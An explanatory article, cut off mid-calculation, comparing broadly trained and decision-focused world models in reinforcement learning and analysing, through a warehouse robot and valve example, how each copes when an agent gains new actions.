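# Broadly trained and decision-focused world models when an agent gains new actions

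## What are the two kinds of world model, and how can an agent's actions expand?

In machine learning, a world model is a learned predictor of what happens after an action in a given situation. An agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a software assistant, uses one to predict the results of actions before taking them. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the cognitive science of the 1960s and to control theory, and attributes its recent revival to newer work on reinforcement learning with learned models and on large-scale video generation.

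Researchers disagree about what a world model should predict. Some train it to predict nearly everything the agent's sensors record. Others train it to predict only what the agent's current decisions require, which seems efficient while the set of actions stays fixed. But engineers upgrade robots and connect software agents to new tools, and a model trained before such a change may be of little use afterward.

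### A robot, a tank and a valve

Suppose a warehouse robot can move along the aisles and carry parcels. One aisle runs past a water tank, which staff fill and drain through pipes the robot cannot control. A gauge shows whether the tank is full or empty.

The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as where the robot is, what it carries and how much water is in the tank. An action is a command the robot can give itself. The reward is a number the designers assign to what happens, here one point for each parcel delivered. The transition probability, written $p(s' \mid s, a)$, is the chance that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For example, if the robot commands itself to move forward on a dusty floor, it might have a 0.95 chance of moving one metre and a 0.05 chance of slipping and staying where it is.

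A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy that produced the training data has its own name, the behaviour policy; in the warehouse it is the routine of whoever or whatever drove the robot while the recorders ran. The value function gives the expected sum of future rewards from each state under a given policy. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a formula that, written out term by term, comes to

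$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \cdots \mid \text{start in } s \text{ and follow } \pi\right].$$

Here $R_1, R_2, \ldots$ are the rewards of successive steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below one, makes a parcel delivered later count for less. Standing near the loading bay with a parcel in the gripper has a higher value than standing empty-handed at the far end. The water level doesn't affect the value, because the best the robot can achieve by moving and carrying is the same whether the tank is full or empty.

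Then an engineer gives the robot a command that opens the tank's valve. The robot earns a reward for opening an empty tank, which needs airing now and then, but opening a full one floods the aisle. Whether the new action is worth taking therefore depends on the water level, which didn't matter to any earlier decision.

### What each kind of model learns to predict

A broad model learns by self-supervision: its developers hold back part of the data and train the model to predict that part from the rest, on varied data and without reference to one task. Dreamer 4, the agent that Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, built for the video game Minecraft, contains such a model. A first network compresses video frames, and it learns to do so by rebuilding images from which the training procedure has deleted a random share of the patches, anything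 from none to nine tenths. A second network predicts the compressed frames that come next, given the player's mouse and keyboard actions where the data include them. No reward enters at this stage. (The data cover a single game, so "broad" here means broad across tasks, and says little about the world outside Minecraft.)

A decision-focused model has to be right only about the quantities that a given task's decisions depend on. The standard example is MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019). MuZero is trained to predict the reward, the value, and the policy that a search would recommend. The training doesn't require its hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the situation inside the network, to hold enough information to redraw the screen. Grimm and colleagues supply the theory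 behind such models with the concept of value equivalence. Two models are value equivalent if they give the same Bellman updates (one-step recalculations of value) for a chosen set of policies and functions.

In the warehouse, training penalizes a broad model of the camera footage whenever it gets the gauge wrong, so the model tends to keep track of the water level. A decision-focused model trained on deliveries faces no such penalty, so it tends not to. Neither result is guaranteed. The decision-focused model may still carry some trace of the water level by accident, and a broad model short of capacity may blur a gauge that fills only a few pixels.

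Many video predictors do not take actions as input. Hou and colleagues call a model passive if it predicts future observations from the current one and perhaps an instruction, and controllable if it predicts them from the current observation and a specified sequence of actions. A passive model can produce a plausible video of the aisle. But it predicts what tends to happen when people and robots behave as they did in the recordings, so it gives a planner little help in choosing between two commands.

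### Two ways to use a model

An agent can consult its model when it chooses an action. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this decision-time planning and counts MuZero as an example. MuZero turns its recent observations into a hidden state. For any candidate action, a dynamics function returns a predicted reward and a new hidden state. Another function uses that new state to estimate a value and suggest promising next moves. MuZero repeats these predictions to build a tree of imagined action sequences, and it favours the first move that its search visited most. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari games.

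The other use comes earlier, when the agent trains a policy on imagined experience and then simply follows it. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as building the imagination into the policy during training. To train Dreamer 4 this way, Hafner and colleagues add outputs for actions and rewards after the video training. They then start the model from recorded situations, let the policy act inside the model's predictions, and adjust the policy towards actions that turned out better than expected. Dreamer 4 thus learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without playing the real game during training.

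A searching agent can consider opening the valve as soon as its model accepts the command as input, but a finished policy has no output for that action. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2019) point out in *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* that the number of parameters in a policy often depends on the number of actions, so it is unclear how to adapt the policy when the list grows. MuZero partly shares this problem, because its search relies on a learned policy to choose which branches to explore. Whether the agent searches or follows a finished policy, its choice can be no better informed than the model's prediction of what the valve does.

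### Four ways to gain an action

Action expansion is any change after which the agent can do something it could not do, or never did, during its model's training. Chandak and colleagues give the examples of a robot that gains new control components and a prescribing system that has to incorporate newly discovered medicines. Such changes are now routine for software agents. The Model Context Protocol, a specification for connecting language models to outside tools, lets the list of available tools change and defines a notification for such changes. Each new tool comes with a name, a description and a schema for its inputs.

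The table sorts such changes into four kinds. Its software agent is an assistant that answers the warehouse's customers.

| Kind | What defines it | Warehouse robot | Assistant with a new tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused action | The model accepts the action as input, but the training data rarely or never contain it | The drive has a reverse command that no recorded driver used | The model's inputs always included a "cancel order" tool, but no log contains a call to it; the assistant now has permission to use it |
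| New combination | The agent builds a new sequence or skill from actions the model already covers | The robot shifts a pallet and drives through the gap | A "notify customer" tool looks up an order and sends a message, two steps the assistant already performs |
| Newly controllable action | The effects appear in the data, done by others, but the agent could not command them | Cameras filmed workers opening the valve | Clerks issued refunds by hand, and the logs show what followed |
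| Unprecedented action | The effects appear nowhere in the data | The valve stayed shut throughout the recordings | A tool reserves a parcel locker, a service the firm has never used |

The valve appears in two rows because the kind of expansion depends on the model's training data as much as on the machinery. The same upgrade can be a newly controllable action for a model trained on the warehouse's cameras and an unprecedented action for a model trained on the robot's own logs.

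New combinations ask the least of a model. If it has the right probabilities for action $a$ and for action $b$, the result of doing one after the other follows by summing over the states in between:

$$p(s'' \mid s, a, b) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, p(s'' \mid s', b).$$

The sum is only as accurate as its terms, so small errors build up over a long sequence, which may also lead into states that nobody recorded. There are also a great many sequences. In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014) count a useful sequence of basic moves as an action in its own right, and observe that the space of such sequences is huge for a humanoid robot with more than 20 degrees of freedom. They model an agent that is aware of only some of its actions and can spend time looking for others. After finding an action, the agent must still learn its transition probabilities.

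The risk with an unused action is harder to notice because the model already has an input slot for it. The model therefore returns a prediction, which may look no different from one based on thousands of examples. If the action's effects aren't recorded under any other name, the agent is as badly placed as it would be with an unprecedented action. For a newly controllable action, the model has examples of the outcome but no link between that outcome and the agent's command. Supplying this link is called action grounding.

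Chandak and colleagues are blunt about the unprecedented case. If new actions can be completely arbitrary, they write, there is "very little hope" of using past experience. To get any further they assume that actions lie in a space where nearby actions have similar effects. Writing $e_i$ and $e_j$ for the positions of two actions in that space, they require

$$\lVert P(s' \mid s, e_i) - P(s' \mid s, e_j) \rVert_1 \le \rho\, \lVert e_i - e_j \rVert_1$$

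for some constant $\rho$. The assumption is reasonable for a new driving speed between two old ones. It gives almost no help with the valve, because opening a valve is not close to moving or to carrying in any sense that the robot's logs could reveal.

### Three things "still valid" can mean

People who disagree about whether a world model still works after an agent gains new actions often have different properties in mind. One is retained distinctions, the differences between states that the model's internal representation still records, such as full versus empty. Another is effect accuracy, how well the model predicts what an action does. The third is decision quality, how good the agent's choices are when it plans with the model.

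The valve example shows how a model can have the distinction but lack the effect. Suppose a broad model tracks the gauge perfectly in two warehouses. In one, the valve opens onto the floor, and in the other, a plate welded behind the valve blocks the flow. If nobody touched the valve during recording, both warehouses produce the same recordings. A model trained on them has the same grounds for predicting a flood in both, so whatever it predicts for opening the valve on a full tank will be wrong in at least one. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves the general result that when the behaviour policy never selects an action, two environments can agree on all the observational data and still differ in what that action does. The result concerns the true distribution of the data rather than a finite sample, so more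 footage of the same kind would not help.

Footage of many other buildings probably includes valves that let water out, so a model trained on it could predict by analogy that this valve will too. The prediction may well be right, but it assumes that this valve resembles the others, and that assumption cannot be tested with the warehouse's own records.

To predict the valve's effects accurately, a model must distinguish a full tank from an empty one. A good decision can be made with a less accurate prediction. For example, a robot whose model predicts half the true volume of water will still leave a full tank alone. A model that is usually accurate can also lead to a bad decision. If the tank is nearly always empty, a model that always predicts a dry floor is right nearly every time, but the robot will flood the aisle when the tank is full. Yu gives demanding conditions under which accurately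 predicting effects is enough to find the best available policy. The model must match the true transition probabilities at every situation and action that the candidate policies can reach, and the search for the best policy must be exact.

The disputed claim is that a broad model stays valid when an agent gains new actions and a decision-focused model does not. This combines two claims. The modest one concerns retained distinctions. It says that a broad model is more likely to have kept the facts that determine a new action's effects, because its training never tied it to the old list of decisions. The ambitious one concerns effect accuracy. It says that the broad model already predicts what the new action does, or will after very little further training. Hafner and colleagues come close to the ambitious claim when they report that Dreamer 4 gets most of its knowledge from unlabelled video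 and needs only a small amount of data with actions attached. Because this result is about linking commands to effects that the video already shows, it is much more relevant to newly controllable actions than to unprecedented ones. The modest claim could hold for all four kinds of expansion even if the ambitious one failed for some of them. Neither claim settles decision quality, which depends on how much new data each kind of model needs before the robot can be trusted with the valve.

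## What does an agent gain by modelling only what its decisions need?

Decision-focused models seem to have their greatest advantage in the resources needed to build a world model, rather than in the new data needed after an upgrade. Predicting everything a camera records should take a larger network and more experience than predicting how many parcels arrive. If nobody ever installs the valve, the effort spent modelling the water gauge was wasted. Modelling only what decisions need can reduce the size of the model, the training data or the computation behind each decision, but the evidence is much better for some of these savings than for others.

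### Different models, same plan

Many planners work by correcting a guess. They start with any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, and they improve it with the Bellman operator of a policy $\pi$:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S') \,\right], \qquad A \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s),\quad S' \sim p(\cdot \mid s, A).$$

The operator sets a state's new estimate to the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected old estimate of the next state. Suppose the robot is one metre from the loading bay with a parcel. The current estimates are 8 for its position and 10 for the bay, and the discount factor is 0.9. Moving forward earns no immediate reward and works with probability 0.95; otherwise the robot stays where it is. The operator replaces the 8 with $0.9 \times (0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 8) = 8.91$. Repeating such updates in every state makes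 the estimates converge to the policy's true value function.

The transition probabilities affect the plan only through these updates, so two models that produce the same updates are interchangeable for the planner. Grimm and colleagues make this idea of value equivalence exact. Choose some policies, collected in $\Pi$, and some functions on the states, collected in $\mathcal{V}$. Models $m$ and $\tilde m$ are value equivalent for that choice when

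$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in \mathcal{V},$$

where the two operators use the rewards and transition probabilities of $m$ and $\tilde m$. A model in which the gauge flips at random between full and empty is badly wrong about the warehouse. It still returns 8.91 in the calculation above, as long as every function in $\mathcal{V}$ gives a full-tank state the same number as the matching empty-tank state. Everything therefore depends on the choice of the two sets, and enlarging either one can only disqualify models.

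Grimm and colleagues also prove that planning with a value-equivalent model, despite what it leaves out, gives the same solution as planning with the true model if $\Pi$ covers every available action and the updates stay within the weighted sums of functions in $\mathcal{V}$.

In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) loosen their group's earlier requirement, asking only that each policy have the same value function in the model as in the environment. Suppose the state splits into $x$ and $y$, and no policy's value depends on $y$, which in their example is the background of an image. A model can then give $y$ any behaviour and still qualify. If the model gets the values right for every deterministic policy, its best policy is also the best policy in the environment. In the warehouse, $y$ includes people walking past, changes in the daylight and, until someone fits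 a valve, the water level.

This theorem is the clearest argument for decision-focused models that learn from busy camera footage. It shows which models would be good enough, but doesn't guarantee that training will find one.

### Why a small model may do better by predicting less

With enough capacity and enough data about every action, a broad model could learn the true probabilities, and it would then be value equivalent for any choice of sets. A model too small to do this is usually trained by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the recorded transitions most probable. Grimm and colleagues state in Proposition 3 that the maximum-likelihood model may fail to be value equivalent even when its model class contains a value-equivalent model.

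Their appendix has a three-state example that translates easily to the warehouse. The robot earns a point for each step that ends at the loading bay. Any command takes it straight back to the bay from either of two side aisles. At the bay it can choose command $a$ or $b$. For each of these commands, the model has one adjustable number $\theta$, the probability of ending in aisle 1, and must split the remaining probability equally between the bay and aisle 2.

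| | $a$: bay | $a$: aisle 1 | $a$: aisle 2 | $b$: bay | $b$: aisle 1 | $b$: aisle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chances | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Fitted to values | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Maximum likelihood sets the model's one parameter to match how often $a$ leads to aisle 1. The model then gives $a$ a 0.3 chance of reaching the bay, half the true chance, so a planner using it chooses $b$. Fitting the model to values instead brings the chance of reaching the bay as close as possible to the true one, because both aisles lead straight back and the difference between them doesn't affect the values. A planner using this model correctly chooses $a$, which earns about 0.71 points per step in the long run, compared with 0.625 for $b$.

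With these numbers, no model in the class is exactly value equivalent, because $\theta$ can't go below zero. If the true chances for $a$ were 0.5, 0.5 and 0, $\theta = 0$ would be an exact solution. Maximum likelihood would still give $\theta = 0.5$, and so a chance of only 0.25 for the bay, which is the situation in the proposition. More data wouldn't help, because the estimate is already the best fit to the true frequencies.

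Grimm and colleagues compared the two training methods on three small tasks. In four rooms, an agent walks through a 68-state grid towards a rewarding corner, and one move in ten goes astray. In catch, which has 250 states, it slides a paddle under a falling ball. In cart-pole, it pushes a cart to keep a pole upright. They trained both kinds of model on the same million transitions, collected by choosing actions at random. Then they planned with each model and scored the resulting policy in the real environment.

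The experiments limited the models by rank. In the two grid tasks, each action's table of transition probabilities had to be the product of two thin matrices, so every prediction passed through $k$ intermediate categories. For four rooms, a full table has 4,624 entries per action, while the two thin matrices have 1,360 in total when $k = 10$. For cart-pole, a similar limit applied to the layers of a neural network.

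In one set of experiments, on four rooms and catch, $\mathcal{V}$ held the value functions of randomly generated policies. Models trained for value equivalence outperformed maximum-likelihood models in every comparison, and by the widest margin when the models were most restricted. But the test favoured them, because the researchers had calculated those value functions exactly, which gave the value-equivalent models information that the maximum-likelihood models never received. A second set of experiments, on catch and cart-pole, is more convincing because $\mathcal{V}$ held only functions of the kind the agent could itself represent, such as randomly initialised neural networks. The value-equivalent models still usually performed much better.

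Both methods had the same million transitions, so these experiments show a saving in model size. They don't show whether a decision-focused model can learn from less data.

### How MuZero's training works

MuZero applies the same idea at a much larger scale. Schrittwieser and colleagues train its three functions (representation, dynamics and prediction) as follows.

1. The agent plays, choosing each move by search. It stores what it observed, the moves, the rewards and the results of each search.
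2. The training procedure picks a stored moment $t$. The representation function turns the observations up to that moment into a hidden state.
3. From this hidden state, the dynamics function works through the next five recorded moves and predicts the reward after each, without receiving any of the later observations.
4. At each of these points the prediction function outputs a policy and a value.
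5. The procedure compares the outputs with their targets and adjusts all three functions together.

The quantity that training reduces is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5} \Big[ \ell_{\text{reward}}(\hat u_k, u_k) + \ell_{\text{value}}(\hat z_k, z_k) + \ell_{\text{policy}}(\hat \pi_k, \pi_k) \Big] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $k$ counts the moves since moment $t$ and a hat marks a prediction. The first term compares the predicted reward with the observed reward $u$. The second compares the predicted value with a target $z$. In board games $z$ is the final result, and in Atari games it is the discounted rewards of the next several steps plus the search's own estimate of what follows them. The third term compares the predicted policy with the policy $\pi$ that the search recommended. The last term discourages large values of the parameters $\theta$.

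No term in MuZero's loss compares a hidden state with an image. Later frames affect the loss only indirectly, because the searches that produced the targets started from them. In their 2021 paper, Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, reducing this loss also reduces a bound on the error in proper value equivalence.

MuZero outscored the best earlier agents on Atari. After 20 billion frames, its median score across 57 games was 2,041% of a human tester's. R2D2, the best earlier agent, had no world model and reached 1,921% after 37.5 billion frames. A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, used only 200 million frames per game and reached 731%, compared with 431% for the best earlier agent trained on the same number of frames.

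It is hard to say how much of this comes from the narrow training target. MuZero Reanalyze learns more from each frame by searching old games again with the latest network to produce new training targets, but an agent with a broad model could reuse its data too. MuZero also beat SimPLe, the best earlier agent that planned with a learned model of the screen, in every game. However, the two agents differed in architecture, search and amount of training as well as in what their models predicted.

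### When better predictions don't give better decisions

A broad model can predict well on average and still lead an agent to choose poor actions. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) calls this objective mismatch. It arises because the usual agent solves two separate problems. The agent first fits a model by maximizing the likelihood of recorded transitions, and then uses the model to find actions that maximize reward.

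Suppose the gauge covers nine pixels of a 64-by-64 camera image. If a model predicts an average grey for the gauge and each of those pixels contributes an error of 0.25, the gauge adds 2.25 to the total error. The other 4,087 pixels might contribute only 0.001 each, but together they add about 4.1. Cutting the background error by 60% therefore lowers the total more than predicting the gauge perfectly. A model with capacity for only one of these improvements will get better at predicting walls and floor tiles, which doesn't help a robot whose decision depends on the gauge.

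Lambert and colleagues tested whether models that predict better also produce higher reward in control, using simulations where the model receives physical measurements instead of images. They gathered 1,000 models of cart-pole and 2,400 of half cheetah, a simulated running robot, and compared the likelihood each model assigned to data with the reward it produced. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward on recordings of expert behaviour, but they found no clear trend on data spread across the whole range of states and actions.

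The researchers also built a bad model on purpose. They started from a cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that lowered the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood rose slightly. An accurate-looking model can therefore lead to poor control, but the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training often produces such models, since the researchers had to search for this one.

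As one remedy, they gave more weight to transitions close to the best known trajectory. This improved control when data sets were small, but it requires knowing a good trajectory beforehand. Performance dropped when they trained models only on points very near the best trajectory, because the controller sometimes strayed to where the model was unreliable. Focusing on the decision therefore helps only if the model also covers the mistakes the agent is likely to make.

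Objective mismatch is now a research area of its own, and Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) survey the proposed solutions in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), agents with a single task can often tolerate the mismatch, but fixing it becomes critical when the environment changes. The same paper warns that agents that explore wherever their model predicts badly can waste experience on random or irrelevant things. A robot might keep watching a flickering lamp, for example, so distractions in the image can use up data as well as model capacity.

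### What it costs to prepare for any reward

Researchers know exactly how much extra data broad training requires in one simplified setting, where the learner keeps a table with an entry for every state and action and cannot generalize between entries. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) splits learning in this setting into two phases. In the first, the learner explores without seeing any reward. In the second, it receives a reward function and must find a nearly optimal policy from the data it already has.

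Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps in an episode and $\epsilon$ the acceptable shortfall in total reward. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of episodes compares as follows:

$$\text{one known reward: } \frac{H^2 S A}{\epsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{any later reward: at least } \frac{H^2 S^2 A}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The second is larger by a factor of $S$. Roughly, a learner with one known reward needs only a single number for each action, the average value of what follows it. A learner preparing for any reward needs the probability of each of the $S$ possible next states, because the reward announced later could depend on any of them.

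For a warehouse with 100 states, five actions, ten steps per episode and an acceptable shortfall of 0.1, the formula for one known reward gives 5 million episodes, and the formula for any later reward gives 500 million. The ratio is more meaningful than either figure because the formulas omit constants. Adding the water gauge doubles the number of states to 200. Preparing for any reward then takes four times as many episodes, or 2 billion, while a learner that knows the gauge is irrelevant can leave it out and still needs 5 million.

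Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, proved that preparing for any reward takes at least $H^3 S^2 A/\epsilon^2$ episodes when transition probabilities can change from step to step within an episode. Earlier algorithms already match this bound. The corresponding lower bound for one known reward is $H^3 S A/\epsilon^2$, so the gap of a factor of $S$ remains.

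With the extra data from Jin and colleagues' exploration, an agent can handle any number of rewards without further experience, whereas a learner focused on one reward has to collect new data for each. By the formulas above, starting again for every task takes as much data as preparing for all of them when there are about as many tasks as states, or about 100 tasks in the first example.

If designers can list the possible rewards in advance and the list is not too long, Ridel and Cohen's algorithm avoids the factor of $S$ in the leading term of its guarantee on the data needed. A second term, $H^4 S^2 A/\epsilon$, still contains $S^2$ and is smaller than the leading term only when $\epsilon$ is below $1/(SH)$. In the 100-state warehouse that threshold is one thousandth, so the guarantee helps little at a shortfall of 0.1, where the second term is larger.

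These results bound how much more data a learner needs to prepare for many rewards instead of one, with $A$ fixed throughout. A learner that has explored every reachable state with five commands can handle a new reward for anything those commands do. The guarantee doesn't extend to a sixth command that opens a valve, because none of the exploration data include it. The bounds are also worst cases for tabular models. Neural networks can generalize across similar states, so a broad model may need far less than $S$ times as much data. A learner with one known reward can still build a full table of transitions, so the bounds compare goals for data collection rather than ways of training a network.

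### TD-MPC2 and its successors

For evidence from neural networks, the strongest line of work on task-focused models is the TD-MPC family, which controls simulated robots. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, describe a model that encodes each observation as a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts the next latent state, the reward and the value. It has no decoder, the component that would turn a latent state back into an observation. Its training reduces

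$$\sum_{t=0}^{H} \lambda^t \left( \lVert z'_t - \mathrm{sg}(h(s'_t)) \rVert^2 + \mathrm{CE}(\hat r_t, r_t) + \mathrm{CE}(\hat q_t, q_t) \right).$$

The first term compares the predicted latent state $z'$ with the encoding $h(s')$ of what the robot observed next, and sg means that training treats this encoding as a fixed target. The other two terms measure the errors in reward and value, and $\lambda$ gives less weight to later steps.

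The first term makes TD-MPC2 less purely decision-focused than MuZero, because the model has to predict its own encoding, including any part that rewards don't depend on. But the loss doesn't require the encoder to keep the gauge, and an encoding without it would be easier to predict.

Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 tasks with the same settings throughout. It learned from less experience than the other methods tested and reached higher final scores. These methods included DreamerV3, a predecessor of Dreamer 4 that trains a policy inside a generative model. The difference was large on simulated humanoids, and on a simulated dog DreamerV3's training tended to become numerically unstable.

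These savings in data are real, but they may not all come from the narrow model, because TD-MPC2 also plans before every action, while DreamerV3 follows a policy it has already learned. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) treats the progress from Dreamer to TD-MPC as evidence for planning at decision time. Most of the tasks supplied measurements such as joint positions, and only ten used images, so they are a weak test of whether ignoring the background helps.

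Later versions need still less experience. In *EfficientTDMPC*, Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026) start from BMPC, a recent member of the family, and reach BMPC's final performance with 57% fewer environment steps across 14 humanoid tasks and 28 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. They describe this as the best sample efficiency so far on both sets.

Their changes target a weakness of all planning with learned models. A planner that searches for high predicted returns tends to find the places where the model overestimates them. They average predictions from several dynamics networks and over several planning lengths. When they train the policy on the planner's choices, they also add an optional penalty for uncertain estimates, which steers the policy towards actions the model has been trained on. This penalty is sensible while the set of actions stays fixed, but it would discourage the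 agent from using an action it has just gained. BMPC and its successor are both task-focused, so the 57% measures progress among task-focused models, not an advantage over broad ones.

*Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), which presents a competing method, reports that a modified TD-MPC2 succeeded in only 25.3% of attempts when it learned many tasks at once on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks. The official multitask version learns from a fixed collection of 545 million transitions, whereas the modified version learned by interacting with its environment. A competitor's test of a system it had modified is weak evidence that TD-MPC2 fails in general, but it does suggest that TD-MPC2's strong results depend on how it is trained.

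These models can be small. The standard single-task version has about 5 million parameters, according to *Dream-MPC* (2026), and Hansen and colleagues trained one agent with 317 million parameters to perform 80 tasks. They argue that dropping the decoder lets modestly sized models learn from large data sets. These parameter counts alone don't establish that, because they don't show how large a model with a decoder would have to be to perform as well.

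The savings are least clear in computation per decision. Each imagined step in TD-MPC2 takes little computation, because the model updates a latent state of 512 numbers instead of generating an image, which would have 12,288 numbers even at 64 by 64 pixels in colour. But broad models can also plan in a compressed space without generating images, and TD-MPC2 takes many imagined steps. It samples sequences of actions, scores each by its predicted rewards and final value, shifts the sampling towards the better ones, and repeats. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* puts the total at about 9,200 predicted latent states for every action.

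A policy trained in advance, as in Dreamer 4, needs no such search. MuZero can also play Atari well with little search. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that it needed only a single simulation per move to do so and gained almost nothing beyond about 100. On a physical robot, the delay matters as much as the amount of computation. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026), which builds on TD-MPC2, notes that the computation has to finish within the control cycle. Otherwise, the robot carries out an action it chose for a situation that has already passed.

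## Why can a new action break a decision-focused model?

Decision-focused training saves capacity by leaving out whatever doesn't affect the policies it covers, and those policies can only use actions the agent already has. A new action makes new policies possible, and which of them is best may depend on facts the model left out. The model can then be wrong about the new action, and errors about old actions that used to be harmless can now lead to bad decisions.

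### More policies, fewer acceptable models

Let $\mathcal{M}(\Pi, \mathcal{V})$ be the set of value-equivalent models, out of all those that a given network or table can represent, for the policies in $\Pi$ and the functions in $\mathcal{V}$. In their 2020 paper, Grimm and colleagues prove that this set can only shrink as the demands grow. Their Property 3 is

$$\Pi' \subseteq \Pi \ \text{ and } \ \mathcal{V}' \subseteq \mathcal{V} \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \mathcal{M}(\Pi, \mathcal{V}) \subseteq \mathcal{M}(\Pi', \mathcal{V}').$$

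A model that passes a long list of tests also passes any shorter list taken from it, but a model that passes the shorter list may fail the longer one. In the limit where $\Pi$ contains every policy and $\mathcal{V}$ every function, only the true model can pass (Property 2), so a network that can't represent the true model will fail.

While the actions stay the same, designers can make a model as faithful as they like by adding policies and functions. A new action creates policies that designers could not have added earlier. A robot with ten states and two commands has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ deterministic policies, which pick one command in each state. With a third command, it has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$. Each of the 58,025 additional policies uses the new command in at least one state, and a model that passed for the original 1,024 may fail for any of them.

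### Counting what the training leaves open

Proposition 2 in the same paper measures how much freedom a model still has after passing the tests. It assumes that the states and actions are finite and the rewards are known, so only the transition probabilities are in question. Writing $\mathbb{P}(\Pi, \mathcal{V})$ for the set of transition tables that are value equivalent to the true one, the bound is

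$$\dim\left[\mathbb{P}(\Pi, \mathcal{V})\right] \le |\mathcal{S}|\left(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - mk\right).$$

The left side is roughly the number of entries that can still vary independently. $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. $m$ is the number of policies in $\Pi$, provided that no policy's list of action probabilities in any state is a weighted sum of the others' lists in that state, so $m$ can't exceed $|\mathcal{A}|$. $k$ is the number of functions in $\mathcal{V}$, provided that none is a weighted sum of the others, so $k$ can't exceed $|\mathcal{S}|$.

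The bound comes from subtracting equations from unknowns. A transition table has one row for each state and action, and each row has $|\mathcal{S}|$ entries, which makes $|\mathcal{S}|^2|\mathcal{A}|$ unknowns. For each policy $\pi$, function $v$ and state $s$, value equivalence imposes one linear equation on the model's probabilities $\tilde p$:

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} \tilde p(s' \mid s, a)\, v(s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, v(s').$$

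That gives $|\mathcal{S}|mk$ equations. If no policy in the set takes an action, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is zero for that action in every state, and its probabilities drop out of every equation.

The next table applies the formula to ten states. The last column adds the rule that the probabilities in each row must sum to one, which the bound does not include.

| Case | Unknowns | Equations | Bound | With rows summing to one |
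|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 actions, 2 policies, 1 function | 200 | 20 | 180 | 160 |
| 2 actions, 2 policies, 10 functions | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 actions, the same 2 policies, 10 functions | 300 | 200 | 100 | 90 |
| 3 actions, a third policy that takes the new one, 10 functions | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

With two actions and ten functions, the tests determine every entry in the transition table. Adding an action that neither policy takes leaves 100 entries undetermined, or 90 if each of the ten new rows must sum to one. Ten states allow at most ten linearly independent functions, so testing more value functions can't reduce that number. Testing a policy that takes the new action can reduce it, but computing that policy's true Bellman updates requires data on what the action does.

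This count would be the same for a perfect broad model of the same records. Like the model with two policies and ten functions, it would have the true probabilities for both old actions and 90 unknown numbers for the valve. The particular problem with a decision-focused model is that it may be unable to use data on the new action when they arrive.

### When full and empty become one state

A model can treat two states as one, at no cost, if nothing the agent can do brings out a difference between them. *Bisimulation* is the classic exact version of this idea. By the definition in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), two states $s$ and $\bar s$ may belong to the same class only if, for every action $a$ in $\mathcal{A}$ and every class $C$,

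$$r(s,a) = r(\bar s,a) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{u \in C} p(u \mid s,a) = \sum_{u \in C} p(u \mid \bar s,a).$$

Two states can be merged only if every action gives the same reward in both and the same chance of landing in each class. A merger that meets this condition for moving and carrying may violate it once $\mathcal{A}$ includes opening the valve.

Training for values allows a similar merger. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the loss in value-aware model learning, a close relative of value equivalence, doesn't penalize errors about features that are irrelevant to every value function in the chosen class.

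Suppose the tank is empty 95% of the time and the robot's model has merged full with empty. Opening the valve earns 10 points if the tank is empty and costs 100 if it is full. Leaving the valve shut earns nothing. The engineers then collect plenty of data by having the robot open the valve at random times, and they fit a prediction for the new action on top of the existing model. For the merged state, the best possible prediction is

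$$0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times (-100) = 4.5.$$

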